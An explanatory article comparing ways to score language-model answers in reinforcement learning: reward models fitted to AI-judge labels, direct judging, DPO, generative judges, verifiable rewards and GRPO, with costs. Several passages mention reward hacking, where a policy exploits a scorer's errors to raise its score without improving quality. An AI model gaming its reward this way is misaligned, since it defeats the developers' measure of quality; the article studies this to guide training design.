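# Reward models and verifiable rewards: should AI-judge preference labels be used to train a reward model?

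## What are reward models, AI-judge labels and verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and updates to the model make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is a model used as the scorer. Developers usually build one from preference labels, each of which records that one answer to a prompt is better than another. People wrote the first such labels, but many now come from an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. In mathematics and programming, a program can often score the answer instead, by comparing it with a known one or running the code against tests. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward.

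A developer can use an AI judge in several ways. The judge's labels can train a reward model, which then scores answers without the judge. The judge can also score every answer itself during training. Or the developer can train with verifiable rewards and use the judge's labels only to evaluate the resulting model.

The choice matters more than it used to because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model that Reflection AI introduced in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many. GPU-hours somewhat overstate reinforcement learning's share of compute, because much of the time is spent generating answers, which uses the chips less fully.

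### The training loop

By the time reinforcement learning starts, pretraining has taught the model to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers has taught it to respond to a request. The loop then repeats one cycle many times. The policy, meaning the language model in training, samples one or more answers to each prompt in a batch. The scorer gives every finished answer a number. The training algorithm converts the number into an advantage, an estimate of how much better this answer is than the policy's usual answer to the same prompt, and adjusts the policy's parameters accordingly:

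change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log P(answer | prompt)

The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The adjusted policy then generates the next batch of answers, so the training data stay on-policy, meaning they show what the model does now, including its mistakes. The cycle works the same way whether the score comes from a program, an AI judge or a reward model, so it makes sense to compare them.

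Many developers also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty exists mainly because of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without raising the quality the score was meant to measure. It is optional. Several teams that train reasoning models, including those behind Magistral and Skywork OR-1, left it out, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. His explanation is that their reward functions were less prone to over-optimisation than a reward model, and that dropping the penalty let the policy explore further over a long run.

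### How an AI judge labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelling procedure from Google. The judge receives a preamble that explains the task, sometimes a few worked examples, then the prompt with its two candidate answers, and finally a stub such as "Preferred Response=", which is naturally continued by a single token, "1" or "2". The researchers took the probabilities that the judge assigned to these two tokens, rather than sampling one, and rescaled them to sum to one. The result, for example 0.8 and 0.2, is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only which answer was preferred.

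In a variant, the judge first writes out its reasoning about the two answers, and the researchers add that text to the prompt before reading the probabilities. This requires the judge to generate much more text. On a summarisation task, with the simpler of two preambles, it raised the judge's agreement with human raters slightly, from 76.1% to 77.5%.

The judge's verdict also depends on which answer comes first. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to the judge twice, in opposite orders, and counted how often it picked the same position both times. PaLM 2 L, the largest of their three judges, did so on 18% of pairs, the middle-sized model on 21%, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, on 56%. In these cases, the largest model picked the first answer 94% of the time, while the smallest picked the second 99% of the time.

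Averaging the two runs corrects for this position bias. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. It favoured whichever answer came first, but it favoured A more strongly (0.8) than B (0.6), so the average of 0.6 shows a mild preference for A. If the judge's choice depends only on position, the two probabilities average to about 0.5, and the label carries almost no information about which answer is better. Averaging removes the bias but doesn't make the judge better at telling which answer is better. With averaged labels, PaLM 2 XS matched human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L and 50% for guessing.

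That last figure is comparable to the 73–77% rate at which human raters agree with one another in the same collection, but the judge was probably tested on easier pairs. For the summarisation test, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human rater had expressed high confidence.

### From labels to a reward model

A label concerns two answers, but the training loop needs a number for one. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength and that item A beats item B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

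P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a reward of 3.7 is meaningful only relative to the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

To fit such a model, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They run it on both answers of a labelled pair and adjust it to lower the loss. With a hard label in favour of A, the loss is −log P(A beats B). With a soft label q, the loss weighs both outcomes:

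loss = −[q × log P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × log P(B beats A)]

If the reward model currently scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the model's probability that A wins is 0.69. Under a hard label for A, the loss is 0.37, and training pushes the scores further apart. Under the soft label of 0.6 from the example above, the loss is 0.69 (matching the probability only by coincidence), and training pulls the scores together because the model's probability is higher than the judge's. The best gap for that soft label is 0.41, which gives the minimum loss of 0.67, whereas under the hard label a wider gap always lowers the loss. Soft labels therefore preserve the difference between a near-tie and a clear win, which hard labels discard, provided the judge's probabilities deserve some trust.

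*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that started the large-scale use of AI labels to train reward models, found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones when the judge answered immediately. When the judge reasoned first, it tended to settle on an answer in its reasoning, which pushed its probabilities towards 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside the range of 40–60% to the nearest edge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this limited the reward gap that a label could imply to 0.41. Without the clamp, the trained policies gave more extreme responses.

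The method takes its name from a "constitution", a short list of written principles that replaced human labels for harmlessness. In the first, supervised phase, a model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. In the second phase, that model produced two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a judge picked the better answer using one of 16 principles chosen at random. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, fitted one reward model (which they called a preference model) to the whole set, and trained the policy against it. Reinforcement learning used the same prompts and 965,442 more, so the reward model mostly scored answers to prompts that the judge had never labelled. The ability to score such answers is the main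 attraction of fitting a reward model, but these scores also have the least evidence behind them.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful than earlier ones trained entirely on human labels. Part of that advantage may come from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers were told to favour answers that engaged with a sensitive question over answers that dodged it, whereas the older human labels were collected without that rule and had probably rewarded dodging. Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, changing the source of the labels while keeping most of the procedure the same. Human raters preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time, and the human-label policy's summaries to the baseline's 73% of the time. They split evenly when they compared the AI-label and human-label summaries directly. AI labels did better on harmlessness,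 with 88% of answers rated harmless against 76% for human labels.

So a reward model can learn something useful from a judge, but it can also learn the judge's faults. Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Training a reward model on many labels reduces the effect of noise, because random errors tend to cancel out. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out, so the reward model learns it as part of what makes an answer good.

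### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

Verifiable rewards avoid that problem on tasks where a program can check the answer. For example, a developer can ask a model for the sum of all primes below 20 and have it put the final answer in a marked box. A one-line program then extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known correct outputs and gives 1 if every test passes. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests that pass.

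Learning from correct answers is an old idea in reinforcement learning, and several groups had tried it on language models by 2023. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented training recipe. The recipe kept the existing objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. They changed the term because many different programs can pass a test suite, even when nobody has a single true solution to compare them with.

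Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) brought the approach to wide attention. Its first-stage model, R1-Zero, was trained with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. The developers did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale runs. The final round of training for R1 itself, however, combined checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

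R1 used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which its developers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates what score to expect at each point of an answer by training a further network, the value model, which is itself a large language model. GRPO does without it. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group supplies its own standard of comparison:

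advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say the policy samples eight answers and two pass the check. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the other six. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective on any single batch. The drift penalty is a separate term whose weight can be zero, as in the formulation for right-or-wrong rewards in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

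If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Before training, many developers therefore discard problems that the starting model almost always or almost never solves, often keeping those it solves 20% to 80% of the time.

Critics object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers hardly differ. One correct answer among eight receives +2.65, where subtracting the mean alone would give 0.88. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. Lambert points out that this has a drawback, because a lone success on a hard problem may be the most useful example for training the policy.

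GRPO works with any score, but the source of the score matters because GRPO can magnify tiny differences. If a reward model gives one answer 0.81 and the other seven 0.80, the formula again gives the higher-scoring answer +2.65, as though it alone had solved the problem. One pass among seven failures normally reflects a real difference, but a gap of 0.01 in scores from a reward model or a judge may not.

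### Five uses for a judge's labels

The oldest use of AI-judge labels is to fit a reward model. The judge generates the labels once, before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward model then scores every answer the policy produces. Because the judge doesn't have to run during reinforcement learning, it is practical to use a large one.

Direct judging uses the AI judge's scores as the reward during training, without fitting a reward model. Lee and colleagues prompted a model to rate a single answer from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. A judge that gave 7 and 8 a probability of one half each would therefore return 7.5. They then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. Rating answers singly takes fewer calls than comparing them. Eight answers to one prompt need eight ratings, but they form 28 pairs, and comparing every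 pair in both orders would take 56 calls. However, a judge that can pick the better of two answers in a comparison may still rate both a 7.

A developer can also train the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, with no separate scorer and no sampling. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this by way of a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β). Turn that relation round and the reward can be read from the policy:

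r = β × log [P_policy(answer) / P_start(answer)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference replaces the difference between the reward model's scores in the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has made the better answer e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as before, and the worse one e times less likely. The implied gap is then 0.2, which gives the better answer a 0.55 probability of winning. Further training widens the gap. DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but its pairs usually come from an earlier policy or from other models, so it may never address the mistakes the current policy makes. The loss can also fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster, and it is unclear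 which answers become more likely instead. Online versions of DPO reduce the first problem by having the policy write new pairs during training for a judge or a reward model to label.

Developers can also use labels to train a generative reward model, a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They reward the judge when its verdict matches a trusted label. The trained judge can then score answers directly or label new pairs. Lambert doubts that most developers need to build one, because the leading general models already get extensive training in judging. He makes an exception for tasks that depend on private information not found on the public internet.

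The remaining option is to keep the labels out of the reward and use them only to monitor a policy that learns from something else or to compare finished models. Lee and colleagues did a little of this alongside their main experiment. From each training run, they took four saved versions of the policy that scored well with the reward model, used an off-the-shelf language model to estimate how often each one beat the supervised baseline, read about a dozen examples themselves, and kept the best version. The policy never trained on these judgments, so it could not learn from them what the judge preferred. But the researchers used them to choose a version, and even a choice among four favours one that happens to match the judge's preferences.

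## Is it better to fit a reward model or to ask the judge directly?

The published comparisons mostly favour asking a judge directly over fitting a model that returns a single number, but each also changed something else. In some, the judge was larger than the fitted model, and in others it gave a different kind of label. One advantage of fitting is that, with a weak judge, the fitted model can be more accurate than the judge whose labels it learned from.

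### What fitting adds

The most obvious gain from fitting a reward model is speed. Lee and colleagues describe fitting one to AI labels as a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In their summarisation experiment, the large judge labelled about 92,000 pairs, reading each pair in both orders, for a total of fewer than 200,000 readings. The policy then made eight passes over roughly 117,000 Reddit posts. At one summary per post in each pass, the reward model had to score more than 900,000 summaries. It was built on the small PaLM 2 XS, so each score took little compute.

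Fitting a reward model also averages out the judge's random mistakes. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer in 35% of pairs, at random. Any one label is then unreliable, but across thousands of pairs in which one summary keeps the main point and the other leaves it out, the judge still prefers the better summary 65% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the better summary's score is higher by log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The errors shrink the gap between the scores without reversing it, and GRPO largely undoes this by rescaling scores within each group.

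Lee and colleagues' figures fit this account. Their smallest judge agreed with human raters on 62.7% of summary pairs, while the reward model fitted to its labels agreed on 66.4%. Their largest judge did better than its reward model, at 78.0% against 74.2%. Fitting can average out many of a weak judge's errors, but a strong judge makes fewer of them, so the accuracy lost through imperfect copying can outweigh the gain. The comparison is rough because the judges were probably tested on easier pairs. The reward models also started from a model already fine-tuned to write summaries, which may explain part of the gain over the small judge.

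Asking the same judge repeatedly did not have this effect. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 lines of reasoning for each pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement with human raters fell from 78.0% to 76.2% with slightly random sampling and to 72.8% with very random sampling. They suspect that the sampled reasoning was worse than the judge's most likely reasoning.

A fitted reward model scores all the answers to a prompt on one scale. A judge that compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no ranking to train on. If the three preferences are equally strong, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Having one scale is convenient for training, but the fit assumes that such a scale exists. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this assumption is unreasonable when the labels pool the opinions of many raters.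 An AI judge that applies a different principle to each pair, as in Constitutional AI, arguably produces the same kind of mixture.

### What fitting loses

A fitted reward model has no information about quality beyond its labels and its own pretraining. Swamy and colleagues show this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that says processing a dataset cannot add information about whatever produced it. Fitting a reward model and using it to score new answers from the policy are both forms of processing. The model scores a new answer by extrapolating from the judge's earlier verdicts, while a judge asked directly reads the answer and evaluates it.

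The fitted model also goes stale. Developers usually fit it to answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, and training makes the policy's answers less and less like those in the labelled pairs. The scores become least reliable for the answers the policy is learning to write, and a policy trained hard enough will exploit the errors. Developers can periodically label new answers and refit the model, but Lee and colleagues consider this time-consuming. A judge used directly avoids this particular problem because it was never fitted to the old answers.

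It is hard to tell from a reward model's accuracy how much is lost by training it to copy the judge. Lee and colleagues fitted one reward model to labels from a plain prompt and another to labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The detailed prompt produced slightly better labels, but the reward model fitted to them agreed with only 74.2% of held-out human preferences, compared with 77.9% for the other. Yet when they trained a policy against each reward model, human raters preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt policy 59% of the time.

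### Direct judging against a fitted model

Lee and colleagues also ran the first direct comparisons of the two approaches. In their main experiment, policies trained with AI and human labels performed almost equally well, as they did in helpful dialogue (63% and 64% against the fine-tuned baseline). Both policies learned from a reward model, so these results don't show whether fitting one is better than asking the judge directly.

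A further experiment compared the two methods, using PaLM 2 XS as the judge to save compute. One policy learned from a reward model fitted to the judge's preference labels, and the other learned directly from the judge's ratings of its summaries on a scale from 1 to 10. Human raters preferred the directly judged policy to the baseline 74% of the time, and preferred the reward-model policy to the baseline 68% of the time. When they saw the two policies' summaries side by side, they chose the directly judged policy's summary 60% of the time.

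Some of this advantage came from length, since raters tend to like longer summaries. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates for summaries of equal length, direct judging still came out ahead, but by a smaller margin. The directly judged policy would have beaten the baseline 65% of the time, compared with 59% for the policy trained with a reward model, and it would have won 56% of the head-to-head comparisons.

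Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result: direct judging avoids the information lost in distilling the judge into a reward model, and it avoids staleness. But their two policies differed in other ways. The fitted model learned from comparisons, where PaLM 2 XS had a strong position bias, which can't affect a judge that rates one summary at a time. The judge also wrote out its reasoning before comparing but not before rating. The labelled pairs came from an older OpenAI dataset of summaries written by other models, so the reward model was off-policy from the first step of training. To isolate the effect of distillation, the researchers would have needed to fit a third reward model to the judge's 1–10 ratings of the policy's own summaries.

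Subject to those reservations, the policy trained with direct judging by the small model won 74% of comparisons against the baseline, while the policy trained with a reward model fitted to the much larger PaLM 2 L's labels won 71%. The researchers did not compare the two policies head to head. In helpful dialogue, where the direct judge was the same model the policy started from, direct judging won 66% and a reward model fitted to the large judge's labels won 63%.

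### Can the policy learn from the labels without a scorer?

DPO offers a test of whether a reward model is worth having, because it learns from the same labelled pairs without one. In theory the reward model should add nothing. Swamy and colleagues show why by treating a policy as a reward model. Let the reward for an answer be the log-probability that some policy π gives it:

r(answer) = log π(answer | prompt)

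A developer can then run reinforcement learning on that reward, with a bonus for keeping answers varied as a simple stand-in for the drift penalty. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. Since e^r is π(answer | prompt), and those probabilities already sum to one, reinforcement learning returns π. The developer could have reached the same policy by fitting π directly to the labelled pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same policy whenever the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimisation is exact. With one further assumption, they prove the same for DPO with its drift penalty.

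In practice, the routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained small open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy with DPO on human preference pairs. For another, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, scored them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both policies took the same number of training steps with the same settings. In comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the policy trained with the reward model did better. Even a policy already trained with DPO improved when the researchers trained it further against a reward model fitted to the same labels.

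Swamy and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Both methods used the same drift penalty, so that could not explain it. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples did not simply make the optimisation easier. But the reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same pairs, and the more accurate scorers were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

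Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that, for many tasks, judging is simpler to learn than generating. In their maze example, a scorer only has to learn that a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every cell. If training tends to find simple functions first, a limited set of labels may be enough to learn a good scorer but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well by that simple scorer, and this search is much smaller than DPO's. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as one the policy's size, and that a much larger one did no better.

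This is a good argument for having a scorer, but it doesn't show that the scorer should be fitted. The data processing inequality applies to a fixed set of labels, and a developer with an AI judge can always get new information by asking for labels on what the policy is writing now. Neither of Swamy and colleagues' methods had that option. In a run closer to the AI-judge setting, they took all the summaries from the fine-tuned policy and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Training against a reward model from that starting point only roughly matched ordinary DPO, although it still improved a policy already trained with DPO. So some of the benefit of fitting may disappear when the labels already cover the policy's own answers.

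The argument also assumes that judging answers is easier than writing them, which may not be true for language models. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that these models are often better at writing answers than at telling which answer is better. If so, a developer with access to a strong model might do better to train on its answers than to use its preference labels.

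Sharma and colleagues tested this with prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. They fine-tuned each base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4 compared a GPT-3.5 answer with one from the fine-tuned model, and they trained the model on those labels with DPO. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Fine-tuning followed by DPO usually scored higher than fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, in some cases by more than ten percentage points.

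But when GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, policies fine-tuned only on its answers matched or beat those trained on its preference labels, for every base model. Adding GPT-4's labels after this fine-tuning brought little or no improvement. The results were similar when Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the demonstrations and supplied the labels. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a judge stronger than the teacher that wrote the demonstrations.

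In a simulated choice among 100 actions, the teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the untrained student's on the 40th. Even with 500,000 correctly labelled pairs, training with a reward model cannot bring the student to the teacher's level, because the student almost never tries the best actions and the labels can only rank what it tries. Copying the teacher works better, but preference learning can overtake it if the student's samples include actions better than the teacher's.

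The experiment is limited evidence about reward models because it used DPO and collected labels only once. The same model also served as judge and evaluator. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour the policies trained on its preferences, but an evaluator may also favour answers that imitate its own. Copying also requires a stronger model, so a developer training the strongest model available has to rely on judging being easier than generating.

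### Generative judges against single-number scorers

More recent experiments use judges that write out their reasoning. *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) describes reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model, a method from Meta that also forms part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026). The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters. It trained on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, and no scorer had access to the reference answers. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions and its accuracy on a physics benchmark after training against each scorer.

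| Scorer used in training | Type | Parameters | Maths (%) | Physics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM | Fitted, single number | 8 billion | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Fitted, single number | 8 billion | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-RM | Fitted, single number | 7 billion | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 8 billion | 35.7 | 15.7 |
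| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted judge | 1.7 billion | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted judge | 120 billion | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted judge | 32 billion | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | Trained judge | 32 billion | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The best of the fitted models raised the maths score by less than one point, while the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge raised it by nearly seven. This is not a fair test of fitting, because the three fitted models were off-the-shelf, had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and had not learned from labels on this policy's answers. A Llama judge of similar size did no better than they did, but Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own answers, beat all three. Neither size nor writing a verdict explains this pattern, but the Qwen3 models' extensive training in reasoning might. On physics, which the training problems did not cover, the large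 prompted judges had no advantage over the stronger fitted models.

The gap is also smaller on open-ended requests, where no answer key exists and preference labels matter most. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the same small policy on 1,000 real user prompts, with the original Qwen3-1.7B as judge. This policy won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length, and the policy trained with Skywork's reward model won 43.0%. On the hard prompts in ArenaHard 2.0, a similar benchmark, the judge-trained policy won 8.5% and the Skywork-trained policy 6.0%. On creative writing, the policy trained with Athene's reward model did slightly better than the judge-trained one, at 15.8% against 14.7%, even though training with Athene's model had made the policy worse at mathematics.

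The judge got those results by comparing every pair among eight answers. When it rated answers one at a time, the policy trained with it won 5.3% on the hard prompts, below Skywork's 6.0%. Comparing each answer with one randomly chosen answer gave 6.3%, and judging answers in threes gave 10.1%. A fitted model needs only one quick pass per answer, so the judge's advantage here depended on using much more computation per score.

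Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *URPO*. They trained two kinds of reward model on the same five public preference datasets. The standard scorer reads a single answer and returns a number, while the generative reward model reads several answers together and writes a score for each. They then used each one with GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. In both cases, programs checked the mathematics and coding answers, so the reward models scored only the open-ended ones.

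The policy started at 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0. It fell to 36.4 when trained with the single-number scorer and rose to 42.2 with the generative reward model. When the policy started instead from a fine-tuned version that scored only 14.5, it reached 28.3 with the single-number scorer and 39.4 with the generative model. This is the clearest evidence that a judge that writes its scores can beat a model fitted to output a single number when both are trained on the same labels. The reason is unclear, because only the generative model could also compare the answers with one another. Both models learned from preference labels, so the result supports using a different kind of reward model rather than an untrained judge.

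### Training the judge on the policy's own answers

The last row of the table shows the effect of training a judge. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem from the policy they intended to train. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers assembled a balanced set of 18,774 examples from these labeled answers. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B to judge the answers, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy on held-out answers from the same policy rose from 70% to 81%.

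An 11-point gain in the judge's accuracy raised the policy's maths score by only 1.5 points, from 41.9 to 43.4, and the policy did worse on one of the five competitions. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute part of this to problems on which the policy's answers are all correct or all wrong, where no judge can help.

The source of the judge's training answers also mattered. The researchers trained two more copies of the judge in the same way, one on answers from a Llama model and one on answers from the larger Qwen3-8B. Both became more accurate on the kind of answers they had trained on, but policies trained against them scored 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the 41.9 for the policy trained against the untrained judge. So a generative judge can have the same mismatch as a fitted reward model if it learns from a different model's answers. Training the judge on the starting policy's answers removes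 the mismatch at first, but the policy moves away from those answers as it learns.

Sharma and colleagues found a weaker effect in their DPO experiments. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on labels for its own answers and 68.5% when trained on labels for Llama 7B's. In these experiments the labels trained the policy directly, and one answer in each pair came from the teacher in both cases, so a mismatch could matter less.

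The trained judge also did better than GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that had labelled its examples. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the scorer reached 41.3, compared with 43.4 for the policy trained with the smaller judge. GPT-OSS-120B had the reference answers when it wrote the labels but not when it acted as the scorer, so the labels contained information that direct judging lacked. This is a strong reason to train a scorer on labels whenever the labeller has information that will be unavailable during reinforcement learning.

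Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge its own answers, but its judging accuracy stayed at about 57%. The resulting policy scored 37.8 in maths, compared with 38.8 when the judge was untrained. They conclude that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. This seems right for training a judge by their method, but too strong as a rule about direct judging, because using the untrained Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge had still raised its maths score from 35.2 to 38.8. Lee and colleagues' policy also improved when the judge was the same model the policy started from.

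URPO deals with staleness by using a single model as both policy and judge, so that the judge changes whenever the policy does. Each training batch can contain three kinds of task. On reasoning problems, a program checks the model's answer. On preference data, the model scores several answers to the same prompt, and its reward is Kendall's τ, which measures how well its ranking matches the labelled one:

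τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If the model ranks four answers and gets five of the six pairs right, its reward is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers, reads them together, and gives each a score, which becomes the reward for that answer. Lu and colleagues leave out these prompts for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge before its scores are used as rewards.

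With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 in maths, compared with 42.2 and 32.7 for the separate generative reward model. With Qwen3-8B, URPO again scored higher on AlpacaEval (39.3 to 36.8), but the maths scores were almost identical (39.6 and 39.8). Programs checked the maths answers in both methods, so any gain in maths had to come indirectly, from learning to judge.

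The method still depends on preference labels. Without them, the model scored only 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better answer, not far above the base model's 57.2. With preference labels and reasoning problems, it scored 85.2, beating the separate generative reward model's 83.6. But that model had not been trained on open-ended prompts, and it scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues' best judge and best policy were therefore different models, trained on different data mixtures.

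## What does each source of reward cost?

Many of the judges that did best in these comparisons also used far more computation per score, so the choice depends partly on cost. The costs that matter are obtaining labels, fitting a model to them, scoring each answer during training, and repeating the first two steps when the policy has moved away from the labelled answers. The largest of these is different for each source of reward.

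| Source of reward | Labels | Fitting | Scoring one answer | When the policy moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward model | One or two judge calls per pair | A short training run | One quick pass through a model | New labels and another fit |
| Direct judging | None | None | At least one judge call | Nothing |
| Trained generative judge | Verdicts from a stronger judge or an answer key | A longer run, often with reinforcement learning | Often hundreds of written tokens | New verdicts and more training |
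| Program | Problems with reference answers or tests | None | Almost nothing to match an answer, more to run code | Harder problems |

### The price of a label

AI labels first became popular because they were cheaper than human ones. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI judge could label a pair of Reddit summaries for about $0.06 at GPT-4's prices. The judge would see each pair twice, once in each order, reading 830 tokens and writing 61 each time. A human label would cost $0.67 at the rate Google Cloud then charged for annotation. For their full set of 92,000 pairs, AI labels would cost about $5,500 and human labels about $62,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the AI judge.

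AI labels have become so much cheaper that this comparison is now mostly of historical interest. In 2026, Haimaker, which resells access to models, listed *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-BF16*, a large model with public weights, at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. At those prices, the same label would cost about a tenth of a cent, and all 92,000 about $104. Labels this cheap make it affordable to fit a reward model, but also to skip the reward model and ask the judge about every answer.

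### When fitting pays for itself

Suppose a developer buys N labels at a judge price of j each, spends F on fitting, and then pays m each time the reward model scores an answer. If training produces S answers, the two approaches cost

fitting = N·j + F + m·S

direct judging = j·S

Fitting is cheaper once

S > (N·j + F) / (j − m)

Suppose a judge call costs $0.002, a reward-model score costs $0.00002, and training the reward model takes 100,000 labels plus $200 for fitting. These figures are invented, but the judge price is realistic, because at Haimaker's rates it would pay for a judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 600. The labels cost $200, which brings the upfront cost to $400. Each answer scored by the reward model instead of the judge saves $0.00198, so the break-even point is $400 / $0.00198, or about 202,000 answers.

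When the reward model's price is tiny compared with the judge's, the rule simplifies to N + F/j, the number of labels plus the number of judge calls that the fitting budget would buy. In the example, that is 100,000 + 100,000, or 200,000 answers. A developer who plans to score fewer answers than that would save money by using the judge directly.

A run that scores 1.2 million answers is well past this point. Direct judging costs $2,400, while fitting a reward model costs $424, including $24 for scoring. But the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and each new fit on another 100,000 labels adds $400. Five fits over the run would cost $2,024 in total, which is still less than direct judging, but a sixth would raise the total to $2,424, slightly more than direct judging.

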